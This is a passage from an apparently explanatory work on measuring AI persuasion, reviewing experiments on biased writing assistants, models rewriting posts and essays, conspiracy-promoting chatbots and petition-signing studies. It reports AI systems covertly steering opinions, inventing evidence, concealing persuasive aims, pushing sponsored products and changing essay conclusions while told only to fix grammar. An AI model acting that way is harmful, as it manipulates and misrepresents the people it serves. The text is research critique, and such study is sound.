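The researchers also compared participants by writing time. The assistant moved the average post by 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds, and by 0.20 (d = 0.34) among those who took four to six minutes, which is plenty of time for five sentences. Convenience therefore seems to explain only part of the effect. This comparison is weaker than the main one because participants chose how long to spend, and slow writers may have cared more about the subject or held firmer views.

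### Why noise cannot explain the gap

A noisy survey question could make equal effects look unequal, and the attenuation formula (observed d = true d × √reliability) shows how noisy it would have to be. Assume that the assistant had the same true effect on both measures and that the text scores had a reliability of 0.9:

1. The true effect would be 0.50/√0.9 = 0.53.
2. The average survey effect was (0.22 + 0.19)/2 = 0.205, so the square root of the survey's reliability would be 0.205/0.53 = 0.39.
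3. The survey's reliability would be 0.39² = 0.15.

That would mean 85% of the variation in answers to a simple question about social media was random. Even the pessimistic estimates that Zaller and Feldman discuss put error at half the variance or somewhat more. With a reliability of 0.5, the survey should have shown an effect of about 0.37.

Noise may explain part of the gap, but most of it needs another explanation, even under different assumptions. For noise to explain the whole gap, the survey's reliability would have to be 0.17 if the text scores contained no error, and below 0.15 if they contained more error than assumed. Allowing for sampling error, a rough 95% interval for the average survey effect reaches up to 0.27, which would require a reliability of 0.26. That is still implausibly low for a question of this kind.

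### How suggestions enter a post

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied the writing process by having 19 people write with a similar assistant and then interviewing them while replaying the session. Participants described starting with their own ideas, then using their pauses to decide whether they agreed with the text on the screen. Many had a low standard for accepting it. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media and had not intended to discuss fake news, harassment or mental health, but accepted critical suggestions about them because, "no matter how negative the suggestions were, they weren't wrong".

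Rejected suggestions also influenced what people wrote. Some participants put the model's idea into their own words. Another, who disliked social media, wrote rebuttals to the model's suggestions, which favoured it. A count of accepted words misses both kinds of influence, and rebuttals move the text away from the model's position.

Bhat and colleagues then analysed 1,291 of the sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections and about friends and family. People who saw suggestions on a topic were more likely to write about it, even after the researchers accounted for the suggested text they had accepted. That association is partly circular, because the assistant based its suggestions on what people had already written. The difference between the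 groups isn't circular, because the researchers assigned the assistants at random.

Posts and survey answers may differ because a person can agree that social media spreads false news and still think it does more good than harm. Judges would label a sentence about false news as critical, while the survey measured people's overall verdict. The assistant influenced which plausible points people made, and those points could change the balance of a five-sentence post much more than the balance of everything its author knew about social media.

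The timing of the effect fits this account. Posts written with the critical assistant were more critical from the first sentence, and the difference did not grow as people wrote. It should have grown if the model had been convincing people gradually.

### Attitudes that shift without accepted text

The survey effect was small but probably real, because a larger project by some of the same researchers found it again on other issues. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants, published in *Science Advances* as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026). *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some received GPT-3.5 suggestions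 favouring testing, and some read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing. In the second, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had measured these participants' attitudes weeks earlier, so they could observe change directly.

Attitudes moved towards the assistant's side by almost half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. If answers were about as spread out as in the basic-income study by Velez and colleagues, this shift would be a d of roughly 0.35, larger than in the 2023 experiment. In the second experiment, the attitudes of people who wrote without the assistant did not change. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, reports that the views in participants' writing also converged on the model's position.

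About 30% of the assisted writers in the testing experiment accepted no suggestions, and their attitudes shifted too. They were a self-selected group, so the comparison with everyone who wrote alone is not randomised. But selection probably made the measured shift smaller. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the model accepted less of its text. If the same was true here, those who accepted nothing started further from the model's side, and would have seemed less favourable to testing than those who wrote alone if the assistant had had no effect.

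This result does not fit well with the researchers' explanation that the assistant works partly by getting people to write its views. Their evidence is that suggestions changed attitudes more than the fixed list of arguments did. Bhat and colleagues' interviews suggest how both findings could be true, since people who never press tab may still write about the model's ideas in their own words. But people read the list only once, before writing, while suggestions kept appearing as they wrote. In the 2023 sessions, suggestions were on the screen for nearly two minutes of a task that took about four. Longer exposure alone could explain the stronger effect. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism.

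In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants before they wrote, and others immediately afterwards, that the assistant was biased. Neither message reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. The result is also some evidence against a demand effect, because participants who had just heard that the assistant was biased could reasonably guess that the researchers hoped to see resistance.

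### Texts that move when their authors do not

In all these experiments people wrote and thought at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the change in a text is a change of mind. This problem does not arise when a model rewrites existing posts and the people who wrote them never see the result. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models existing Twitter posts on subjects such as abortion, feminism and climate change, and asked the models to improve the writing while preserving its voice and meaning. They compared each rewritten post with human posts already labelled for or against, and kept only the rewrites that had stayed on the original side.

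Google's Gemma 3 12B still made the posts more favourable on every topic except atheism, where it made them less favourable, and the other models showed broadly similar patterns. The opinion a model expressed when asked directly only partly predicted the direction of the shift (r = 0.41). On atheism, the models expressed a favourable view but tended to make people's posts less favourable. Nobody's opinion had changed, but a researcher who had only the texts would have measured a shift in opinion.

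In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found larger changes in some essays. They gave three models 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, along with a human expert's comments on how to improve them. Even when told to correct only the grammar, the models sometimes altered the argument. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because their persistent drawbacks outweighed the benefits. A model correcting the grammar wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and that the country should wait only until it could introduce the cars efficiently.

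The evidence that models changed the conclusions of these essays consists mainly of such examples. The researchers also measured overall similarity in meaning and found that the models' revisions changed the essays more than the students' own revisions did, and in a common direction. But an essay can change a lot by this measure without changing sides.

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them access to a chatbot, and about half of those used it to generate much of their text. The share of essays that took neither side was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among these heavy users than among people without access. The researchers conclude that the essays fail to convey what the writers think. That may be right, but participants with access chose how much to use the chatbot, and someone with no strong view about money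 and happiness has more reason to let it write the essay. The randomised comparison is between everyone with access and everyone without it. Heavy users did say afterwards that their essays were less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied with them as people who had written alone were with theirs.

*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* avoids the problem of self-selection by comparing two texts from each writer. The project involved 2,939 writers and 11,091 readers, who judged texts without knowing how they were produced. In its main study, 1,501 British writers rated their agreement with political propositions and wrote a paragraph on each. A model then produced another paragraph from the writer's rating, notes or finished text, and the writer edited it until it reflected their opinion. Readers judged the writers of the AI-assisted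 paragraphs to have views 4.5 points more extreme, on a 0–100 scale, and to be 7.8 points more confident.

The results held when the researchers used the model's unedited paragraphs, so the extra extremity was there before the writers read them. This makes it unlikely that the text was more extreme because the model had persuaded the writers and the text accurately described their new opinions.

A follow-up with 769 writers supports the same point. With the ordinary assistant, the paragraphs seemed 7.4 points more extreme than the writers' own. For another randomly chosen group, the software generated several drafts and picked the one predicted to stay closest to the writer's stance, and the gap fell to 3.4 points. Similar people with similar opinions appeared more or less extreme depending on how the software chose between drafts. Only instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance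 made no clear difference (6.2 points).

Human review did little to correct the paragraphs. In the main study, writers edited only 23% of them and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, although most disliked the idea of an assistant making their politics look more extreme. When they preferred it, just over half said it reflected their opinion better. They may sometimes have been right, because the researchers define distortion as a departure from the writer's own paragraph, and people who write cautiously or badly may sound less certain than they are. The rating each writer gave before starting is a better standard for judging which paragraph misrepresents them.

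### Beliefs that move when posts do not

The gap can also be in the opposite direction. In the last of their four experiments on promoting and debunking conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues repeated the procedure of the first and added a writing task. The 1,272 participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to share it publicly. Each participant talked to one of four models, which the researchers had permitted to invent evidence.

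Three of the models mostly did as instructed, and they moved belief by broadly similar amounts in both directions:

| Model | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory (points) | Change in belief when told to argue against it (points) | Change in people who would share a post for the theory, when told to argue for it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | +8.8 |
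| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | +4.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | +8.5 |

The fourth, GPT-5.2, attempted to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was supposed to. It usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

Debunking changed what people would post much more than promotion did. Across all four models, arguing against the theory reduced the share of people who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points and raised the share who would post against it by 22.2. Arguing for the theory had the modest effects shown in the table's last column. The increases for Claude and Grok just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057 and 0.061), so they are better described as small and uncertain than as absent. In conversations where the models followed their instructions, the effect of debunking on posting was about three times as large as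 that of promotion. Across all conversations the ratio was 28, but this is a poor measure of persuasion because GPT-5.2's refusals pulled the denominator, the average effect of promotion, close to zero.

These results combine what people wrote with how likely they were to share it. Five language models rated each post from 0 (against the theory) to 100 (for it), and the researchers used the median as the post's stance. Their main outcome is the stance minus 50, multiplied by the likelihood of sharing as a fraction. Suppose one person writes posts with a stance of 80 both times, but their likelihood of sharing rises from 20% to 70%. Their score goes from 30 × 0.2 = 6 to 30 × 0.7 = 21. Another person changes sides, from a stance of 80 to one of 40, and remains 20% likely to share. Their score goes from 6 to −2. The first person's score changes more, by 15 points against 8, even though their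 stance stayed the same.

The percentages have a similar ambiguity. A post counts as favouring the theory if its stance is above 50 and its author is more than 50% likely to share it, so the percentage falls if people change their argument or become reluctant to post. Reluctance can't explain the rise in posts against the theory, because for that people must have written different posts or become more willing to share posts that already opposed it. Costello and colleagues also showed participants their original post after the conversation and asked how likely they would now be to share it. Because the text is the same both times, a change in that answer reflects only a change in willingness to share.

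People whose belief changed more also tended to change more in what they would post. Individual changes in belief and in the combined posting score correlated at r = 0.41 when the models argued for the theory and r = 0.34 when they argued against it. These correlations are modest, but measures of change are noisy. If each change had a reliability of 0.40, as in the earlier example with Ruth's answers, two measures of exactly the same change would correlate at only 0.40 on average. The modest correlations are therefore weak evidence that belief and posting are separate. The gap between the average changes is much stronger evidence. A correlation can't reveal that gap, because adding 20 points to everyone's change in belief would leave the correlation unchanged.

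Debunking shifted posting 9.7 points more than promotion did (interval 5.3 to 14.2), even among people whose belief had not moved towards the model's side. This comparison is only suggestive, because people who resist a debunking chatbot may differ from people who resist one that promotes the theory.

The experiment also had no control group that discussed an unrelated topic. Costello and colleagues omitted one because earlier studies had found that unrelated chats barely changed beliefs, but such chats might still change what people post. If writing a second post made everyone about 8 percentage points less likely to share one supporting the theory, true effects of about 16 points in each direction would appear as a fall of 24 points after debunking and a rise of 8 after promotion, close to what the researchers observed. But a general reluctance to post would also have reduced posts against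 the theory, and debunking increased those by 22 points. Writing a second post could therefore explain the whole difference in size between the two effects only if it turned people against their theories regardless of what the chatbot argued.

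## Ratings of agreement, trust and influence

Ruth rated her chatbot four out of five for helpfulness and said that it had "not really" changed her mind. Such answers cover at least five different things, rather than a single judgement of how persuasive the AI was, and Ruth could score high on some and low on others.

| Question about Ruth | Typical evidence | Why it may be high although her opinion hasn't changed |
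|---|---|---|
| Did she agree during the conversation? | She types "fair point" or stops objecting | She wants to be polite, or to finish |
| Does she trust the AI? | She rates it as reliable or sincere | She trusted it already |
| Does she think its arguments are strong? | She rates them from weak to strong | She knows a stronger argument on the other side |
| Does she find it balanced? | She rates its fairness | She shares its slant |
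| Does she think it changed her mind? | She says that it influenced her | She credits it with a view she already held |

### Going along and accepting

People often have social reasons for agreeing during a conversation. In 1958 the social psychologist Herbert Kelman distinguished compliance, in which people go along with someone in public to win approval or avoid trouble, from private acceptance, which he called internalisation. People should comply only while the person they want to please can see their answer. If Ruth types "fair point" just to end an argument, her slider rating after the chat should be the same as before it.

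Most AI studies collect the final slider rating after the conversation, so politeness towards the chatbot probably does not explain the shifts they find. But the researchers still see the answers, and participants could adjust them to please the researchers, which would be a demand effect. Jakesch and colleagues found little sign of either problem in their writing experiment. Participants' comments did not suggest that they felt obliged to follow the assistant, and only about 14% guessed that the study might concern its effect on opinions.

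Silence is also hard to interpret. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less, and the model persuaded them more. Pilot participants had described an AI's position as fixed, or doubted that it could hold an opinion at all, so there seemed little point in trying to change its mind.

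A coder who counted objections in the transcripts might conclude that people who believed they were talking to an AI agreed with it more, when many of them just saw no use in arguing. Tomaino thinks that arguing less left them more open to the other side. That is plausible, but the researchers randomised only what people believed about their partner, not how much they argued. People also stop objecting to an argument when they find it convincing, so some may have argued less because they were already persuaded.

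### Influence that people do not report

Jakesch and colleagues asked participants who had used their one-sided writing assistant whether its suggestions were "reasonable and balanced". Only 10% of those who shared the assistant's view said no, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. More than half of those who disagreed still said yes. But the question combines two judgements. A suggestion that social media spreads false news is one-sided but reasonable, so some participants may have noticed the slant and still agreed with the description.

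The researchers also asked whether the assistant had "inspired or changed my thinking and argument". About 34% of those who shared its view agreed, as did about 20% of those who didn't. A rough calculation suggests that the assistant also shifted what some people wrote without their noticing, which these percentages alone don't show. The average post had shifted by 0.29, so even if 34% of all participants had noticed the assistant's influence, they would have had to shift by an average of 0.29/0.34 = 0.85, or about one and a half standard deviations, to account for the whole effect.

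The same reasoning doesn't work for the survey answers. The favourable assistant raised the share of favourable answers by only 10 percentage points, but more than 10% of participants reported being influenced.

A question the researchers included for another purpose provides better evidence that participants' attitudes changed without their noticing. At the end of the study, participants were asked what they had thought about social media before the task. Random assignment should have made the groups' earlier opinions about the same, but the assistant still shifted people's answers by 0.14 standard deviations. Some participants seem to have adopted the assistant's view and then remembered having held it all along. Others may have wanted to look consistent.

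This shift also affects the comparison between 34% and 20%, because the researchers used the remembered opinions to decide who had already shared the assistant's view. They probably counted some people the assistant had persuaded as having agreed with it from the start.

### High ratings for less accurate arguments

Costello and colleagues ran experiments in which chatbots promoted or debunked conspiracy theories, and participants rated the chatbot straight after the conversation. In the first experiment, the chatbot that argued for the theory got better ratings on most questions than the one that argued against it, although it made more false claims and the two changed beliefs by about the same amount.

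| First experiment | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Information they had not heard before (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Strength of arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| Adversarial to collaborative (−2 to 2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| False claims, by automated fact-check | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Average change in belief towards the chatbot's side (points) | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| People who moved at least 40 points | 7% | 16% |

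The chatbot that promoted the theories had stronger ratings, which would suggest it was more persuasive, but the difference between the two chatbots' average effects was well within chance. The other chatbot was more than twice as likely to produce a very large change of mind.

Participants had picked theories that they found partly credible, so the debunking chatbot had to challenge their judgement, while the one promoting the theory supported it. Costello and colleagues suggest that this is one reason people found the debunker more adversarial. They also suggest that arguments for a conspiracy theory seem more informative because they go against what people expect.

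In the second experiment, which left GPT-4o's usual safeguards in place, the chatbot promoting the theory again scored higher than the one debunking it for new information (d = 0.38), argument strength (0.28) and collaboration (0.28). People saw no clear difference in bias between the two chatbots in either experiment, although in the second one 22.8% of the promoting chatbot's claims were false, compared with 4.5% of the debunking chatbot's. Ratings of bias are therefore a poor way to detect misinformation.

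It is less clear whether these preferences hold across all four experiments. The paper's abstract presents them as a general finding, but a later comparison that pools the conversations in which the models followed instructions suggests the opposite. The averages from the first two experiments are more reliable than either overall statement.

### Changed decisions and unchanged evaluations

Personalised advice can change what people choose without changing what they think of the adviser. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 Americans with investing experience ranked three anonymised drug companies as long-term investments. GPT-5.4 then argued for one of the six possible rankings, which the software chose without regard to the participant's own, and participants ranked the companies again. For a random half of participants, the model tied its arguments to facts about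 the person, such as their job, age, income and values. For an independently chosen random half, it matched its tone to the participant's personality.

Arguments tied to people's circumstances raised the share who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2% and brought rankings closer to the one the AI recommended. Matching the tone had no statistically significant effect after correction for the number of tests.

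Participants then gave eight ratings, of which only perceived influence clearly changed. This average of three questions about whether the AI had affected their decision rose from 4.46 to 5.20 on a seven-point scale when the arguments were personal (d = 0.41). Ratings of the AI's responses, the correctness of its ranking, its intelligence, its trustworthiness and people's willingness to use it again barely changed. Likeability was 0.24 standard deviations lower, but the study was too small to distinguish this from no change.

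For the ratings that barely moved, the researchers could rule out only effects larger than 0.4 standard deviations, which is about the size of the effect on perceived influence (0.41). Personal arguments may therefore still have raised trust a little.

These participants could notice influence more easily than the people who used the writing assistant. The screen showed the AI's ranking next to their own, and they answered the questions about influence after ranking the companies a second time. Someone who had just changed their ranking could base their answer on that change, without any insight into their own thinking.

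Rahman and colleagues describe the rankings as behaviour, but no money depended on them, so they are closer to attitudes in the sense used here. The rankings also disagreed with another measure of the same preferences, in which participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how likely they would be to invest in each company. The conversation widened the gap between the ratings of the AI's top and bottom choices by 27.6 points when the arguments were personal and by 27.4 when they weren't. If the researchers had used only the sliders, they would have concluded that personalising the arguments made no difference.

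Greater influence also went with lower approval in two comparisons within the experiment. The AI's recommendation did not depend on a participant's first ranking, so chance determined the distance between them. People who started further from the recommendation moved further towards it (r = 0.40), partly because they had more room to move, but they rated it as less correct (r = −0.23). Experienced investors rated the AI higher for ethics and sincerity than less experienced ones did (5.46 against 4.75, on a scale from 0 to 7) but felt less influenced by it (4.29 against 5.14). The comparison by experience was exploratory, and the two groups may differ in other ways.

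### Four conversations over four weeks

The Talk2AI study repeatedly took several of these ratings from the same people. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italian adults hold four weekly conversations with one of four language models. Each person discussed one topic, either climate change, health misinformation or maths anxiety. After every conversation, participants rated the strength of their initial arguments, which the researchers call conviction, and how much the conversation had changed their views. They also rated how human the model seemed and divided an imaginary €100 between themselves and a relevant charity.

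Participants' conviction mostly changed little, and those who began highly convinced rarely became much less so. Their reports of changed opinions varied more, with many answers between 60 and 90 on a 100-point slider. Carrillo and colleagues think their participants mostly had temporary impressions of influence rather than more durable changes in conviction.

The wording of the questions could produce the same pattern. Someone can believe that their initial arguments were strong and still decide that the chatbot's were better, and would then score high on both conviction and change. Participants also gave their first conviction rating only after the first conversation, so the ratings don't capture any effect of that conversation. If people change most when they first hear the arguments, the later ratings would look stable even though the chatbot had influenced them.

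The title's claim about susceptible people has a similar weakness. Participants who trusted language models more reported more change, but trust may make people more likely to say an AI influenced them without making them easier to influence. Separating these two effects would require a comparison group and a measure of opinion from before the first conversation, and the study had neither.

The imaginary donation adds little to the other measures. Carrillo and colleagues recorded how many euros people kept, so a higher score means a smaller gift. Personal traits and features of the conversation explained 5.5% of the variance in these amounts, compared with 17.4% for reported change and 11.1% for conviction. The amounts may depend on things the researchers didn't measure, or a single imaginary choice may be very noisy.

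### Using ratings to pick the more persuasive message

Health campaigners often show people several draft messages and run the one rated most persuasive. In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed this practice using 151 pairs of messages with data on both ratings and actual effects. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of pairs, which was not significantly better than the 50% expected by chance. The ratings may have had some value, since a rough 95% interval runs from 50% to 66%, but a campaigner who relied on them would have chosen the weaker message about two times in five.

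Supporters of the practice cite *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2007), a meta-analysis of 40 results by Dillard, Weber and Vail. After correcting for random error, it found a correlation of 0.41 between people's ratings of a message and their attitudes. But that correlation is across people, so it doesn't show whether higher-rated messages change attitudes more, which is what a campaigner needs to know. The breast cancer trials had the same gap.

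People who rate a chatbot's arguments higher may also change their attitudes more, even when the higher-rated chatbot has the smaller average effect. In an invented example, three people rate chatbot A's arguments 5, 7 and 9 out of ten, and their attitudes move by 2, 8 and 14 points. Three others rate chatbot B's arguments 4, 6 and 8, and their attitudes move by 4, 10 and 16 points. Across all six people, ratings and movement correlate at 0.88, but A has the higher average rating (7 against 6) and B has the larger average effect (10 points against 8). It is easy to infer wrongly from such a correlation that the higher-rated chatbot is more persuasive. O'Keefe's own 2018 review contained a version of this mistake, which O'Keefe later corrected.

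Asking people to rate a message's effect on them, instead of its quality, may help. Baig, Gottfredson and colleagues (2020) compared the two kinds of rating for anti-smoking messages. Ratings of the message were related to how much attention people paid to it, while ratings of its effect on them were related to quitting behaviour (coefficients of 0.36 to 0.66). Similarly, in the stock-ranking experiment, perceived influence rose with the personal arguments but ratings of the AI's quality did not. However, Baig and colleagues' result again compares people rather than conditions, and the stock-ranking experiment's two kinds of personalisation are far too few to establish that perceived influence ranks conditions correctly.

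### Awareness, acceptance and willingness to return

Ratings are more useful for finding out how people experience influence than for measuring its size. Researchers studying awareness of influence should also ask the comparison group whether they were influenced, because some people will say that even a neutral chat about pets changed their thinking. If a persuasive chatbot shifts attitudes much more than the neutral chat does, but people don't report more influence from it, much of its influence probably goes unnoticed. Jakesch and colleagues asked only people who had used the assistant, so their experiment doesn't allow this comparison.

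Ratings can also show whether people accept an AI's influence once they know about it. In the stock experiment, participants who had heard personal arguments felt more influenced but did not trust the AI detectably less. They gave those ratings before learning that the software had picked the AI's recommendation in advance. Asking them again afterwards would have shown whether they still thought the advice was fair.

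Willingness to return matters because a chatbot can only keep influencing people who keep using it. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after conversations that promoted a conspiracy theory, and by 0.37 after conversations that debunked one. Being misled therefore did not lower participants' trust, but they rated it before the researchers told them about the false claims.

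## Actions, bets and other behavioural measures

Ruth can move a slider without giving anything up, but to sign a petition she has to hand over her email address, and to bet on the effects of road pricing she has to risk money. Researchers use bets only to find out what Ruth believes, whereas they also measure signatures, donations and votes because these matter whatever she believes. For example, a campaign that collects 10,000 signatures has them even if none of the signers changed their minds.

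Researchers who use bets to measure opinions have to show that people bet what they believe. If they count signatures instead, they only have to show that the chatbot led more people to sign, unless they also treat signing as evidence that opinions changed.

### Paying for accurate predictions

To measure a belief with money, a researcher needs a claim that someone can later check, such as "road pricing will cut city-centre traffic by at least 10% in its first year". Ruth states a probability, q, and the researcher pays her according to how close she was. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a common choice, she gets 1 − (1 − q)² pounds if the claim turns out to be true and 1 − q² pounds if it turns out to be false. On average, she earns most by stating the probability she believes. Suppose that is 70%:

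| Ruth's answer | Payment if true | Payment if false | Average payment she should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75p | 75p | 75p |
| 70% | 91p | 51p | 79p |
| 90% | 99p | 19p | 75p |

Exaggerating to 90% to please the researchers would cost her 4p on average, whereas on a slider it would cost her nothing. Many agreeable people would happily pay 4p, though, so the prizes may need to be larger. An answer of 50% also pays 75p for certain (top row), so people who dislike risk may give answers closer to 50% than their real beliefs, which would make a chatbot's effect on beliefs look smaller than it is.

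Bets can't measure attitudes such as support for road pricing, because no future event will settle whether the policy is a good idea. They also work poorly for beliefs in conspiracy theories, because someone who thinks that officials are hiding the truth has little reason to trust an official report, or a university, to decide who won the bet.

### Weight of advice

When the question has a numerical answer, researchers can ask for an estimate, give some advice and ask again. They summarise the result as the weight of advice, for which *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gives the standard formula:

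weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Say Ruth first guesses that road pricing would cut traffic by 10%. The chatbot tells her 30%, and she revises her guess to 16%. Her weight of advice is (16 − 10)/(30 − 10) = 0.30, so she moved 30% of the way to the chatbot's figure. A value of 0 would mean she kept her first guess, and 1 that she adopted the chatbot's figure. The value falls below 0 if she moves away from the advice and rises above 1 if she overshoots it.

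People who start far from the advice, like some in the stock-ranking experiment, have more room to move towards it. Dividing by the gap adjusts for this.

If Ruth averages the two estimates according to how precise she thinks each one is, a weight of w implies that she treats the chatbot's estimate as w/(1 − w) times as precise as her own. For a weight of 0.30, that is 0.43 times as precise. Equal confidence in both estimates gives a weight of 0.50, which *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI assistance in pathology, describes as generally reasonable for well-intentioned advice that doesn't depend on the person's first estimate. People usually give advice less weight than that and stick too closely to their first estimates, according to the literature review in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025). In one study cited by *Stuck on Suggestions*,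 however, general practitioners who used AI to assess cancer risk gave its advice an average weight of about 0.54.

The formula gives extreme or undefined results when the advice is close or equal to the first estimate. If the chatbot had said 11% and Ruth had revised her guess to 13%, her weight of advice would be 3, and if it had said 10%, the formula would divide by zero. A few extreme values can dominate an average. As with a slider, the average also doesn't show whether everyone moved 30% of the way or 30% of people adopted the advice completely.

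Weight of advice does not depend on whether the advice was good. Ruth's score would still be 0.30 if the chatbot had invented its figure. As with a slider answer, she could also change her estimate out of politeness, and she would lose nothing by doing so unless the researcher pays for accuracy.

### Signing without a change of mind

Suppose the chatbot asks Ruth to sign the road-pricing petition, and this time she does. Her opinion of the scheme may not have changed. She may have favoured it already and never come across the petition. She may find it awkward to refuse after a friendly ten-minute conversation, or feel bound by something she agreed to halfway through. Or the chatbot may have convinced her that councils take notice of petitions, a change in belief that a slider about road pricing would not record.

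Random assignment accounts for people who would have signed the petition anyway, but only the treated group talks with a chatbot that urges them to sign. To measure how much of the effect comes from the request, researchers could add a group whose chatbot talks about recycling and then asks for a signature without giving any arguments.

Researchers can also give people a chance to reverse their choice. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) did this with shopping in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. When a chatbot only placed sponsored products first in its recommendations, 26.8% of participants chose one, which was not detectably more than with an ordinary search page. When the chatbot argued for the sponsored products, 55.5% chose one, even though a label marked them as sponsored. When the chatbot was told to conceal that it was persuading participants, 40.7% chose one.

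The researchers then offered participants cash in place of the product. People who had merely given in should have been quick to take the money, but participants who had faced a persuasive chatbot valued their choices at least as highly as participants who had only seen sponsored products placed first. This is good evidence that they hadn't chosen grudgingly, though it doesn't show that the chatbot's arguments were true. Petition researchers could run a similar test by writing to signers a week later and offering to remove their names.

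### The petition experiments

Five of the researchers who compared AI with expert humans also ran the two petition experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026. They collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. Participants rated their support for a real petition and for the organisation behind it on seven-point scales, chatted with an AI model for up to ten turns, and rated both again. A pop-up window then invited them to sign the petition. Anyone who signed entered a name and an email address, which went straight to the petition's website. The petitions included calls to end the suffering of mother pigs, to oppose facial recognition and to change how votes translate into seats in parliament.

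In the September experiment, five models each used three kinds of persuasion. They gave facts about the petition, gave facts about the organisation, or followed a prompt drawn at random from a pool of 200. Participants could also give away part of a bonus worth between 50p and £4, or click repeatedly to earn the organisation 3p a time. The March experiment compared eight strategies:

| Strategy | What the chatbot tried to do |
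|---|---|
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and outrage with vivid images |
| Implementation intentions | Get the person to plan when and how to act |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values |
| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to explicit promises |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine having done nothing |
| Information about the issue | Give facts and expert findings about the cause |
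| Information about impact | Show what individual actions achieve |
| All combined | Use any of the above, or none |

Conversations with the persuasive chatbots raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with a neutral chat about subjects such as fluoride or recycling. These are large effects for an action that requires people to give their names. But all the persuasive chatbots had instructions to get a signature without revealing that aim, so the effects include any signing that happened only because the chatbot kept steering people towards it.

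The conditions that moved attitudes most did not reliably produce the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was low, at 0.05 in September and 0.18 in March. Conditions in which people said they had learned more had larger effects on attitudes but not on signing. In March, giving information about the issue worked well for changing attitudes but had the smallest effect on signing of the eight strategies.

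That last result matters because information worked best on attitudes in the study of 19 models. Information about what individual actions achieve is just as factual, yet it was among the strategies that did well on signing, so facts as such may not be the problem. People who already think that pigs suffer on farms may need to hear that a signature will help.

This explanation also fits the finding that supporters accounted for most of the rise in signing, while everyone else accounted for most of the change in attitudes. Part of the difference is an artefact of the scale. The researchers counted people as supporters if they gave more than 5 out of 7, so a supporter who started at 6 could rise by only one point, and one who started at 7 could not rise at all. But the scale can't explain why signing rose less among the people whose attitudes moved more. In one set of possible explanations,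 people sign once their willingness passes a threshold.

### What the missing correlation can bear

Both experiments had too few conditions to show that attitudes and signing are unrelated, and combining them helps only a little. If the underlying correlation is the same in both, the pooled estimate is about 0.09, with a rough 95% interval of −0.37 to 0.51. A moderate link is still possible, but a very strong one looks unlikely unless noise has hidden it.

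The experiments could also easily have missed a moderate link. If the true correlation between the effects were 0.5, a study with 15 conditions would find a statistically significant result slightly less than half the time, and one with eight conditions less than a quarter of the time. The analysis was exploratory in September. The researchers preregistered it for March, which guards against choosing an analysis to suit the results, but eight data points were still too few to detect a moderate link reliably.

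Noise in the signing effects is one possible reason for a low correlation, and the March data allow a check. A test of whether the eight strategies differed in their effects on signing gave a chi-squared statistic of 22.4 with 7 degrees of freedom. Chi-squared is a measure of how far the estimates spread out, and if all the strategies worked equally well, it would average about 7. A value of 22.4 or more would turn up by chance only about twice in a thousand experiments. The share of the observed variation that reflects real differences is therefore roughly

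(22.4 − 7)/22.4 = 0.69

Meta-analysts call this share I². The estimate is uncertain because there were only eight strategies, and a rough 95% interval runs from 35% to 85%. But the differences between the strategies' effects on signing were probably not just noise.

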